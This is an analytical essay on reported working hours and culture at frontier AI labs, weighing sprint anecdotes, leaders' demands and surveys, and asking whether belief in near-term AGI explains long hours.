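Mistaking the hours someone works in a sprint for their average can greatly overstate how much they work. For example, an engineer might work 48 weeks a year, with 90 hours in each of four sprint weeks and 55 in each of the rest, for an average of about 58 hours a week. This engineer could truthfully tell a reporter about working 90-hour weeks, and readers could easily assume that every week was like that. To average even 70 hours, the engineer would have to sprint for about 21 of the 48 weeks.

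On-call time confuses counts of working hours in a different way. In one week an engineer might spend 45 hours at work, stay on call for all 168 hours, and get up once to spend three hours fixing a failure. The engineer has worked 48 hours but may reasonably feel that work never stopped.

Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) distinguishes bursts of work from "996", a regular schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which some AI startups have copied from China. A 996 schedule comes to 72 hours a week, which is less than the 90 hours of the engineer's worst weeks but adds up to far more work over a year.

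### The BBC's investigation

On 10 August 2026, the BBC published the most detailed report on working hours at the labs. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs...* (2026) describes the BBC's interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week.

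Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports the same finding in slightly different words, saying that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. This wording doesn't establish whether anyone worked 90 hours every week of a sprint. For example, someone who worked 90 hours in one week of a four-week sprint and 70 in each of the other three would average 75.

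The most specific testimony comes from a former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025 and said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. This is in some ways a stronger claim than the 90-hour sprints, because 70 hours a week for 48 weeks would total 3,360 hours a year, 580 more than the engineer in the example above. The former employee also recalled regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs, and said people went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken".

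This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI startup, except during sprints. The comparison is useful because the same person held both jobs, but someone worn out by 70-hour weeks may have looked for an easier job, so it doesn't show that startups in general demand less than OpenAI.

The lower figure, 50 to 60 hours, has also been attributed to the wrong company. *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working So Much?* (Dellinger, 2026) gives it as the standard week at OpenAI, but TechSpot and Asia Business Daily both say the employee worked those hours at the startup. Dellinger's version understates this employee's usual week at OpenAI by at least ten hours.

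OpenAI has encouraged other companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay. The former employee said OpenAI hadn't tried one itself while they were there. But they left in 2025, and TechSpot dates OpenAI's advice to 2026, so the remark doesn't show whether OpenAI has tried one since.

Meta employees complained more about a lack of control than about the number of hours. One current and one former employee said that Meta moved people onto AI teams with little warning, and that workers called this being "drafted". According to the former employee, anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened its approach, but only after moving many people. Staff described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they weren't working. The former employee also said the work, which included building systems to do software engineering, had no clear endpoint. By contrast, people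 in a sprint can expect their hours to fall after the release.

The pressure at Google also affected people who were not building AI models. Amin Shali, a former employee, said that Google's internal engineering systems failed more often after the company shifted processors and memory to AI projects. Engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. Shali left in May 2026 and reported sleeping better since. Like the Meta employees, Shali did not say how many hours a week people worked.

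TechSpot's account singles out four people: the former OpenAI employee, the two people from Meta, and Shali. It attributes the 90-hour weeks only to "some employees". OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment, so no company confirmed or disputed the hours. Even 50 interviewees from OpenAI and Anthropic would have been about 0.5% of the two companies' staff. Former employees who hated the hours also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who worked normal hours.

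### The 100-hour researchers

The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 22 October 2025 that researchers at the big AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. The Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) describes "a group of core artificial-intelligence researchers and executives". Axios likewise concluded that such hours appeared limited to a small set of highly sought-after experts, some of them earning seven figures. PYMNTS summarised the Journal story under a headline that covers far more people, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*.

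The difference between some employees' hours and the company average matters as much as the difference between a sprint and an average week. If 200 people at a company of 5,000 work 100 hours a week and everyone else works 50, the average is 52. A reporter who interviewed only those 200 would hear truthful accounts of 100-hour weeks from all of them.

A 100-hour week also means working more than 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Someone who sleeps seven hours a night would have less than three hours a day left for eating, washing, travelling and seeing other people. People can do this for a while, but it would be surprising if many did it all year.

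The researchers' own words are less exact than the headline. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind told the Journal that "everyone is working all the time" and that there seemed to be no natural stopping point. This is Sewak's impression, as Sewak cannot have known the hours of thousands of colleagues. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said researchers were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", but gave no figure for their hours.

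Many of those interviewed said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. According to PYMNTS, they also repeatedly said they worked these hours by choice.

Batson's evenings show why even an honest researcher may struggle to say how many hours they work. He no longer had time for social media, and Olson and Bobrowsky write that his only comparable pleasure came from reading colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's Slack channels. This reading might count as work, leisure, or both. A researcher who spends ten hours a week on it, on top of 60 hours of other work, could report either a 60-hour or a 70-hour week.

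In Interconnects' *Burning out*, an AI researcher responding to the Journal article thought its opening captured how the past year or two had felt. The researcher, who often identifies as a work addict, tries hard to fit work into free time rather than fit the rest of life around work. Two people who record the same 65 hours could differ completely in how much they arrange their lives around work.

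Researchers also joke about their hours. Axios relays one joke schedule, "0-0-2", which means working from midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at the weekend, or 166 of the week's 168 hours. In a workplace where people compete over how tired they are, less obvious exaggerations can be mistaken for real estimates.

### What leaders ask for and how they work

In February 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the company's Gemini AI models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity (Ma, *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week...*). He also recommended coming to the office every weekday (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed...*).

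Brin's recommendation of 60 hours a week is weak evidence that anyone works that much. If anything, it suggests that many people worked less, since he had little reason to urge staff to do what they were already doing. The New York Times reported at the time that he complained in the same message about people who worked under 60 hours, and about a few who did the bare minimum. His complaints are some of the better evidence that Google's AI staff kept varied hours, because he wanted longer hours and had no motive to make the place sound relaxed. However, a manager pressing for more effort may underestimate how much people already do.

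Leaders at Meta have demanded more work without specifying hours. According to a TechSpot headline from August 2026, the company's chief technology officer said that staff should use the time AI saves them to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb".

Many accounts of long hours mention Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, usually without a date. Dellinger writes that Brockman documented his own 90-hour weeks "in the past". Brockman's post is from April 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, so it doesn't show how long people work there now that the company employs thousands.

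Time's 2023 profile *Greg Brockman* reports that he worked 60 to 100 hours a week. Former colleagues told the magazine he was the hardest-working person at OpenAI. If they were right, his hours were close to the company's maximum at the time, so they are a poor guide to how long the typical employee worked.

Fortune reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spends weekends with his husband and son at a ranch in Napa, where they hike without mobile phone service. The article does not give his weekday hours, which may be long. But he cannot be on call while he is out of range, so not everyone at OpenAI is always working. A chief executive has more freedom than most employees, and he can be out of reach on a Saturday partly because colleagues are available.

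### Sprints and recovery

In late June 2025, Wired reported that many OpenAI employees had been working about 80 hours a week, and that the company would largely shut down for a week to let employees recharge. Executives reportedly planned to work through the break. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, which gave OpenAI another reason to let them rest.

The break shows that OpenAI's leaders thought staff were tired enough to need one. But it would have done little to reduce average hours, since ten weeks at 80 hours followed by a week off still average about 73 hours a week. The report does not specify how long staff worked 80-hour weeks, or whether such weeks were as common in recruiting or finance as in research.

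One engineer has described working on OpenAI's sprint to build Codex, its coding tool. The engineer woke with a newborn at 5:30 a.m., reached the office at about 7, was up until 11 or midnight most nights, and worked most weekends.

A day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. lasts 16 hours, which adds up to 80 over five weekdays. If meals, travel and the baby took three hours a day, the weekday total would be 65. Ten hours of weekend work would raise it to 75, or to 90 for someone who counted the breaks. The same routine can produce figures 15 hours apart, depending on what a person counts as work.

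The engineer also called the sprint probably the hardest they had worked in nearly a decade, so the rest of their time at OpenAI was easier, perhaps much easier.

### Shorter and more flexible schedules

News coverage rarely mentions frontier lab employees who work 45 hours a week, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect, such as Brin's irritation with staff who worked less than he wanted. The OpenAI employee who guessed that most colleagues see work as just a job was describing attitudes rather than hours, but people with that attitude seem unlikely to volunteer for 90-hour weeks.

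Hours almost certainly differ by team. The Journal's sources were top researchers and executives. The BBC's included technical staff, people Meta had moved to AI projects, and an engineer who had to deal with failing systems at Google. Accounts of the two reports identify nobody who worked in sales, law, policy or recruiting. People in those jobs have their own deadlines, but they don't have to fix a training run that crashes at 3 a.m. The accounts don't mention anyone from xAI either, so neither report is evidence about the hours there.

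Seniority could either lengthen or shorten people's hours. Senior researchers have more responsibility, and Brockman's schedule suggests that some leaders set an extreme example. But they can refuse long hours more easily, because their companies badly want to keep them. Axios reports that in the wider industry, people in their twenties work the longest hours and older colleagues take things more calmly. Younger staff may have fewer family commitments, and they have had less time to learn how such a schedule affects them.

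Legal limits on working hours vary by country. Asia Business Daily notes that US federal law does not limit the hours of employees aged 16 or over. Google DeepMind is based in London, where the law caps the average working week at 48 hours unless an employee opts out. Employers normally calculate that average over 17 weeks, so a few 90-hour weeks can be legal if shorter weeks follow. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many of its London staff have opted out, so the cap does not show how long they work.

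Labs advertise how many weeks of parental leave they offer, but none appears to have published how many weeks employees take or how often they answer messages while away. The engineer on the Codex sprint came back early from paternity leave to join it. This was one person's decision, but it shows that employees don't always take long leaves even when the policy is generous.

Work-life balance scores on employee-review sites such as Glassdoor are less systematic than they look. Reviewers choose to take part, and they rate their satisfaction, not their hours. Someone who enjoys a 65-hour week may give a higher score than a colleague who works 45 hours under a bad manager. The overall scores for Google and Meta cover the whole company, including many employees who don't work on AI. Anthropic has grown so fast that reviews from 2024 describe a much smaller company.

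### Why there is no reliable average

None of the published figures measures hours across a lab. The table lists them by date. A statement counts as a boast if the speaker seems proud of the hours, and as a complaint if they seem unhappy with them.

| Date | Hours a week | Whose hours | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 90 | Greg Brockman | Boast about past weeks |
| 2023 | 60 to 100 | Greg Brockman | Profile of one leader, close to a boast |
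| February 2025 | 60 | Google's Gemini staff | Demand |
| June 2025 | About 80 | Many OpenAI staff before the week off | Complaint about a busy period |
| October 2025 | 80 to 100 | Leading researchers and executives | Part boast, part complaint |
| August 2026 | At least 70 | One former OpenAI employee, most weeks | Complaint about usual hours |
| August 2026 | Over 90 | Some OpenAI and Anthropic staff | Complaint about sprints |

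Averaging the numbers in the table would be meaningless, since one is a request and two describe the same man. The numbers also don't show whether hours rose between 2025 and 2026, because the later figures come from different people answering different questions.

People who report the longest working weeks tend to overestimate their hours the most. The American sociologist John Robinson and colleagues found this by comparing people's estimates with diaries of how they had spent each day. Lab employees could be an exception, but a claim of 90 or 100 hours probably includes some meals, travel and time on Slack. Even allowing generously for this, someone who reports 90 hours has almost certainly worked a very long week.

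Electronic records would avoid errors of memory but introduce others. Badge data miss work done at home and count lunch at the office as work. Code submission times have become a less useful measure of working hours because AI agents can now write code while the engineer is asleep. Anthropic has said that Claude can work alone for seven hours on some tasks.

Spending data have similar limits. Axios cites figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that weekend takeout orders in San Francisco rose during 2025. It interprets the rise as a sign that more people were working on Saturdays. But the data cover many employers and don't measure how long people worked.

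The closest thing to a direct study of working hours comes from outside the frontier labs. A team from the University of California, Berkeley, followed hundreds of employees at a technology company for eight months, which is a much better method than asking people to recall their worst week. Employees who used AI worked faster, but also took on a wider range of tasks and worked longer each day, partly because they had to keep checking its output. This suggests that faster tools need not shorten the working week at the labs either, though the study didn't measure how long people there work.

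Another report Dellinger cites, published by the software company Glean, found that some employees saved as much as 11 hours a week with AI but spent about 6.5 of those hours maintaining AI workflows and fixing mistakes, for a net saving of about 4.5 hours. A lab employee with the same savings could cut a 60-hour week to about 55.5 hours if no other work filled the time.

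## Whether belief in near-term AGI explains long hours

The usual explanation for these long weeks is that people who expect AGI within a few years work more because they think the present months are unusually important. Orosz (2025) writes in *The Pulse #142*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that many people in AI hold a commercial version of this belief. They think the first company to reach AGI will use it to keep improving its technology, and that it will then be "game over" for most competitors. Orosz doubts this prediction but thinks it drives many founders.

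### What the argument needs

Believing that AGI is near gives an employee a reason to work long hours only if they also think that work done before AGI arrives is worth more than work done later, that their own extra hours would make a difference, and that they can keep up those hours for long enough. Even then, the belief explains their long hours only if they would work less without it.

In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Anthropic research scientist Sohl-Dickstein (2025) argues that work done now is unusually important. He told an audience of researchers and students that AI might be able to do their intellectual work in two to five years. He said that these years were plausibly their "last opportunities" to make certain contributions, and that small choices made early in a period of exponential growth could have huge consequences. But he also warned that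 someone could work extremely hard on a project for two years, only to find that they could have waited and done it in three days with a better model. His advice was about which projects to choose, not how many hours to work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a short timeline from "leverage", the difference that effort would make if the timeline were short. Suppose an engineer gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks an hour of work today is worth three times as much if it does. On average, that hour is worth 1.6 times what it would be if AGI were certain to come later. A colleague gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2030 but thinks their own work is worth the same either way, so the higher probability gives them no extra reason to work long hours.

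Three years is also a long time to keep up very long hours. Someone who works 80 hours a week for 18 months and then burns out completely would work about 5,760 hours, allowing for holidays. Someone who works 55 hours a week for the full three years would work about 7,920. The 80-hour schedule makes sense only if the early hours are worth much more than the later ones, or if AGI arrives sooner than expected.

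### The same belief as a reason to slow down or leave

People who write about short timelines on AI safety and effective altruism forums draw opposite conclusions about how to live. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* mentions people who had put parts of normal life on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. *a defence of slowness at the end of the world* favours spending the time on coffee in bed and weekends at the same pub. Ruiz replied in *live like you only have 10 years left* with a case for urgency and intense focus, despite the drawbacks. *Dying with Whimsy* draws both conclusions. It argues that people should do whatever work they can because so little time is left, but that they must avoid burning out, both because there is enough time for burnout to matter and because the life they have left may be short.

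One AI safety researcher outside the labs decided to act as if they had four years before AI development required a big change in their work, and three more before AI transformed the world. They had spent much of the previous year exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made them less productive. They therefore chose to work at the pace of a first-year university student, for whom each month is about 2 percent of the degree.

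Balwit (2024), chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *My last three years of work* that AGI might make the next three years the last in which she worked. She later changed "three" in the title to "five". Her essay is about how people could be happy without jobs. It mentions her own ballet dancing and a well-known AI researcher who was preparing for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing. Balwit doesn't give her working hours, which may well have been long, but she doesn't present the prospect of work ending as a reason to work more.

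Fear of what AGI will do can also lead people to leave their jobs, as it did for Jacob Coxon. Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the labs' models, took leave because of mental strain, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). A count of hours at a lab would miss people who had left or were on leave, so it could make belief look more energising than it is.

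### Other explanations and how to recognise them

If competition over release dates drives long hours, hours should rise before a launch and fall afterwards, by about the same amount for team members who expect AGI in 2028 and those who expect it in 2050. The sprints that lab employees describe fit this pattern, which belief alone would not produce. Commercial rivalry can also be urgent for reasons unrelated to AGI. Orosz gives the example of Magic, a startup that claimed in 2024 that its model could take in 100 million tokens (fragments of words) at once, about 1,000 times as many as mainstream models. Within a year, Google and Anthropic had reduced that lead to between 50 and 100 times.

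If people work long hours for pay and shares, we would expect them to work less once their shares vest or they can sell them. *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (JL, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, gives some support to pay and shares as the explanation, since the small teams on the longest schedules often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. But several researchers who were already millionaires were still working, and said they had not had time to spend the money.

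Orosz asks whether readers would work 80-hour weeks for one to three years in return for $10 million, and thinks it's obvious that most would. Even a small chance of that much money could be enough to make long hours attractive, whatever someone believes about AGI. An 80-hour week adds about 5,760 hours over three years compared with a 40-hour week. A 5 percent chance of $10 million is worth $500,000 on average, or about $87 for each extra hour.

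Belief in near-term AGI can also strengthen the financial motive for working long hours. According to Qureshi, Jasmine Sun found that some lab researchers wanted to secure their own futures in case AI created a "permanent underclass". Sohl-Dickstein expected demand for the best workers to soar before it dropped to almost nothing. Anyone who agrees has good reason to earn as much as possible before demand falls. Pay would then be their immediate motive, but they would care less about it if they thought AGI was 40 years away.

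Performance reviews probably push hours up in the weeks before managers make their decisions, especially among employees who are unsure of their standing. The effect of managers' demands should be clearest when someone changes jobs, because their hours can change within days while their AGI timeline probably stays about the same. The former OpenAI employee who worked at least 70 hours a week may be an example. IT之家's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026) adds that this person had worked far less at earlier technology companies, and that their hours fell again at their next employer. Their views on AGI are unknown, but those views would have had to change twice, in opposite directions, to explain this pattern.

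If startup custom explains the long hours, people at small, young companies should work long hours whatever the company makes, and their hours should fall as the company grows. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired thousands of people since their early days, but no comparable figures show whether their typical working week has become shorter.

If people work long hours because they enjoy the work, they should keep going when nothing is due, and on problems nobody assigned them. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind told the Journal that researchers pursue new ideas in their free time because they don't want to leave any unexplored. A retired engineer told Orosz that her generation worked on computers in much the same way in the 1970s, staying up all night after system crashes. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026) reports Altman's view that people like to compete, create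 and feel useful, and will stay busy even after superintelligence. If he is right, when a person expects AGI may have little effect on their hours. But Altman has an interest in this view, because his company benefits when its staff enjoy being busy.

### Long hours at AI startups

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expects more than 80 hours a week, according to Orosz. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, defended an "extreme performance culture" in which staff routinely work through the weekend and many live at the office. He did not mention AGI in this defence, which he gave in response to questions after Cognition took over Windsurf, another coding company. Wu acknowledged that Windsurf's employees had not expected to join Cognition. Their beliefs about when AGI will arrive presumably didn't change when they joined, so if their hours jumped, the change of employer explains it much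 better than a change in belief would.

Job descriptions at Lovable, whose AI tool builds apps and websites, asked for long hours and for people who thrive under "high urgency, with AGI timelines approaching". This shows that an employer used near-term AGI to justify long hours, but not that the people who took the jobs worked late because they believed AGI was near. The company may also have meant that it had limited time to win customers before more capable AI made its product unnecessary.

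Some firms with no obvious ambition to build AGI make similar demands. The founder of Icon, which makes advertisements, wanted engineers with "no life" who would work seven days a week. Axios describes a job advertisement from the startup Sonatic for on-site work seven days a week, with free housing and a dating service subscription. Fortune (2025) reports that Bay Area startups openly told recruits to expect a 996 schedule. According to the Journal, some wrote 80-hour weeks into employment contracts. Many other companies did not need to, because competition and curiosity already drove their top AI staff.

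People at these firms work very long hours without trying to build AGI. Belief in near-term AGI could still affect hours at the labs, since two companies can have the same hours for different reasons. Employees of an advertising startup may also expect AGI soon and want to make their money before it arrives. Large companies also seldom keep startup hours, so 70-hour weeks would need more explanation at a lab with 5,000 employees than at a startup with 20.

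### How AI tools can lengthen the day

People at the labs may also work longer because they use AI tools. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, a workplace software company, analyzed computer activity from 1 April to 25 September 2026 by 9,140 office workers at 467 companies. The average workday spanned 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for different groups of AI users. These spans are not the same as hours of active work. Heavy users also did 18 more minutes of work outside scheduled hours than non-users.

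The analysis does not show that AI caused the longer days, and its data suggest that AI was not the only cause. ActivTrak's light users spent less than ten minutes a day on AI tools, but even the AI users with the shortest days had spans 48 minutes longer than non-users. Such brief use seems unlikely to create that much work. People who already had long days were probably more likely to use AI.

The Berkeley study is better evidence of how AI could lengthen the working day, because the researchers watched people as they worked. TweakTown reports that the extra work spread into what had been downtime. The researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that AI felt like a "partner" and gave people a sense of momentum, but that people constantly switched their attention and had more unfinished tasks at once. Willison also knew people who were losing sleep because they could not resist "just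 one more prompt".

Like the Berkeley team, ActivTrak did not study frontier lab staff. If using AI does lengthen hours, the effect should be strong at the labs, where people use AI heavily. Hours there should then rise after a better tool arrives, whether or not people believe AGI is near. The tools could also make that belief look like the cause of long hours when it isn't. An engineer who directs AI agents all day may come to expect AGI sooner because the agents keep improving, and may also work longer because someone has to check what they produce.

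### People who have described their own reasons

No frontier lab employee appears to have publicly given both a date for AGI and a usual number of working hours. Josh Batson of Anthropic comes close to linking the two. He told the Journal that his company's concern with building ethical AI fuelled his work ethic, and that he and his colleagues were trying to understand the models faster than the models changed. He compared the intensity to his time in a Covid-19 testing lab. But he would have much the same reason to hurry if he expected AGI in 2045, because that reason depends on how fast the models are changing.

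Nathan Lambert, who trains the open Olmo models outside the frontier labs, is a clearer case of someone who works long hours without expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. In an essay for Interconnects, he describes working to the edge of burnout, but he calls AI progress "a long-haul" and rejects the idea that people will reach AGI and then "all pack it up and go home". He says he works this hard because the standard for a useful model keeps rising and the chance to work at the cutting edge is closing. He compares the work to training as a competitive rower, with tiny margins between success and failure.

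Other people hold short timelines and barely change their plans. Sohl-Dickstein wrote his talk after meeting a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years but planned to spend two years finishing a PhD and then look for a postdoc. In an online discussion, one person whose timelines had shortened kept a nine-to-five job and a plan to retire early, because giving up the savings would make them anxious. Another participant took as little holiday as they could bear, but blamed their past burnout mostly on their workplace and their own psychological mistakes, not on their timelines.

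### A study that could settle the question

No public dataset seems to record both timelines and working hours for the same lab employees. Even if one did, comparing the average hours of those who expect AGI soon with everyone else's could mislead. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, who all work 65 hours a week, and 100 salespeople, who all work 48. If 80 of the researchers and 30 of the salespeople expect AGI soon, the believers average about 60 hours and everyone else about 52. Belief appears to add more than eight hours a week, but the gap arises only because more of the believers are researchers.

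The simplest convincing study would follow people at one lab for a year. Every three months, participants would give their probability of AGI by the end of 2030, using a fixed definition, and keep a time diary for a randomly chosen week. The researchers would also record each person's job, team and pay, along with release dates, and check whether people whose timelines shortened went on to work longer hours than teammates whose timelines had not changed. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers would remove the influence of stable traits such as ambition, and comparing teammates would remove that of shared deadlines.

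Long hours might still change people's beliefs, so the lab could add an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the participants see a new model's results a month before the others. If the results shortened their timelines and they then began working longer hours than the others, belief would be a likely cause, though excitement about the model could also lead them to work more.

If hours in similar jobs have a standard deviation of 12 a week, the study would need about 250 people with short timelines and 250 with long ones for a single comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-hour difference. More than twice that many people answered Anthropic's August survey. A three-hour effect would explain only a tenth of the gap between a 40-hour week and a 70-hour one.

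## How outside accounts of lab culture compare with insider reports

Most people learn about the labs from writers who have never worked at one. These writers tend to describe lab employees as a community of believers, as people who talk up AGI for marketing without believing in it, as people in a panic, or as ordinary technology workers whose employers get unusual publicity. The first two descriptions can't both be right about most of the staff at the same lab.

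### Communities of believers

Critics often compare belief in AGI to religion. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d’Ancona, 2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with a share sale that d’Ancona thinks brings one closer. *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) argues that tech leaders' "eschatology" (their beliefs about the future) is shaping AI in private. An Anthropic investor said that Dario Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information.

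Bucar and the investor are talking about leaders. Testing the claim on employees would require knowing whether most of them hold the same beliefs about AGI, whether the company hires people for those beliefs, and whether doubters have a hard time there.

Some of the best evidence for the claim comes from a Washington Post portrait of Anthropic published in November 2026, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. The Post's reporters spoke to at least 13 people familiar with the company's culture, including some current or former employees. According to the portrait, Amodei leads the staff through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly company-wide talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". 凤凰网 adds that in these talks he opens a sprawling document and speaks at length about AI, politics,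 war and society.

According to the Post, people at Anthropic treat three beliefs as obvious: that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. An employee could hold all three and expect AGI in 2028 or in 2060, so the Post's account could be accurate even if employees' timelines vary widely.

The Post also found that Anthropic had screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. A hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". This supports the idea that the company hired for belief, but part of the evidence is a careers page from May 2022, when Anthropic was about a year old. It doesn't show how strictly the company screened the thousands of people it hired in 2026. The hiring manager's joke also suggests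 that at least some staff could laugh at how the company looked from outside.

Amodei seems to doubt that everyone at Anthropic shares its mission. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) describes his reported concern that new hires had not come for the mission, a much milder claim than the headline. A chief executive preparing to sell shares had little reason to invent such a problem. Amodei has also said that he spends up to 40 percent of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). He would have less need to if every recruit arrived convinced, although a critic could reply that his work on culture is how the company turns recruits into believers.

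Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) is the fullest outside account of OpenAI. Hao drew on interviews with about 250 people, including about 90 current or former OpenAI employees, and presents belief in AGI at the company as close to a religious movement. But Hao also describes one camp that was eager to build AGI and another that feared it, which suggests that employees did not all share a single belief.

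In one of the best-known stories about OpenAI's culture, reported by Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing AI that doesn't do what people want. The story is good evidence about Sutskever and some evidence about the colleagues he was trying to inspire. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's later staff. Sutskever left in 2024, and the company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to more than 3,000 by mid-2025, so roughly three quarters or more of the later staff had joined in between.

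Some employees also express doubts in public. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao, complained on an AI safety forum that people there were not taking the possibility of an AI bubble seriously enough. He didn't think a bubble would mean AI was unimportant, since the internet survived the dot-com crash. But he thought the question affected practical decisions, such as how much of their equity lab employees should sell and how much anyone should say about AGI coming soon.

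### Marketing that the staff do not believe

The title of The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* makes a version of the marketing claim. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that tech "prophets" promote the idea that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. The suspicion is common in newsrooms too. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks the press is still recovering from the cryptocurrency boom, when companies promised to change the world and many turned out to be frauds.

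The claim is that talk of powerful AI helps the companies and that their staff don't believe it. The first part is at least partly true, but a company can profit from a belief that its employees honestly hold. Fortune (2026) called an essay by Amodei on the risks of AI as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want. But it added that this did not make him insincere.

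Statements people make in private, or that could hurt them, are better evidence of what they sincerely believe. In a 2022 internal memo that the Post found in court records, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. He was writing for colleagues, so he was probably not trying to impress customers, though he may have wanted to motivate his staff.

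凤凰网 gives an even earlier example, from Amodei's time at OpenAI. Before the company began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but people who were only pretending to believe in AGI would hardly have held up that much money. In 2026, a board member suggested that Anthropic improve its public image by advertising AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused because he thought AI raised questions of human survival. The company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy scenes, including a row of gravestones.

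These stories mostly concern one man. The evidence about other employees includes Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity when he resigned, and the colleagues who backed him. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Anthropic's August survey is better evidence because it covers a quarter of the company, but it shows belief in rapid progress rather than in danger. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. One employee there guessed that most lab staff don't take their leaders' warnings of extinction seriously. If that guess is right, the marketing claim is partly true.

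Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, is more careful. She recommends asking whether the person making an alarming prediction has a conflict of interest, what evidence they have, and whether their peculiar social circle might have blinded them. Financial motives are a good reason to doubt an executive whose company is about to go public, but a weak reason to doubt Coxon. A social circle can blind sincere people as much as cynics, so Véliz could be right to distrust the prediction even if everyone at Anthropic believes it.

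Outsiders can also make insiders' predictions sound more urgent than they were. Hubinger wrote about the chance of extinction within the next decade, which in September 2026 meant by about 2036. Gilman reported it as a prediction for "this decade", and Véliz used a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030 as her example of an alarming prediction. Both versions shorten the period from ten years to about four, so anyone who read only these would think Hubinger expected dangerous AI much sooner than his own words imply.

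Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the day the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The timing is consistent with a warning meant to promote the product, but also with sincere concern, since someone worried about automated research would find that figure alarming.

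### Staff in a panic

In September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said that "the AI labs are in full panic". The panic was about public opinion, although the quote alone sounds as if employees feared their own models. The labs worried that people disliked AI and hated data centres, and that politicians from both parties might rush to slow the industry down before the election.

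The same article contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI for searches and emails, with an Anthropic data scientist, who watches AI improve all day and then spends nights and weekends with fellow obsessives discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Axios neither names nor quotes the data scientist, who seems to represent a type of employee rather than a particular person. Such people surely exist at Anthropic, but a salesperson, a recruiter or another data scientist there may spend their evenings very differently.

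Headlines can also make a reasoned argument sound desperate. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a strong but calmly worded statement that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once someone grasps how serious the stakes are.

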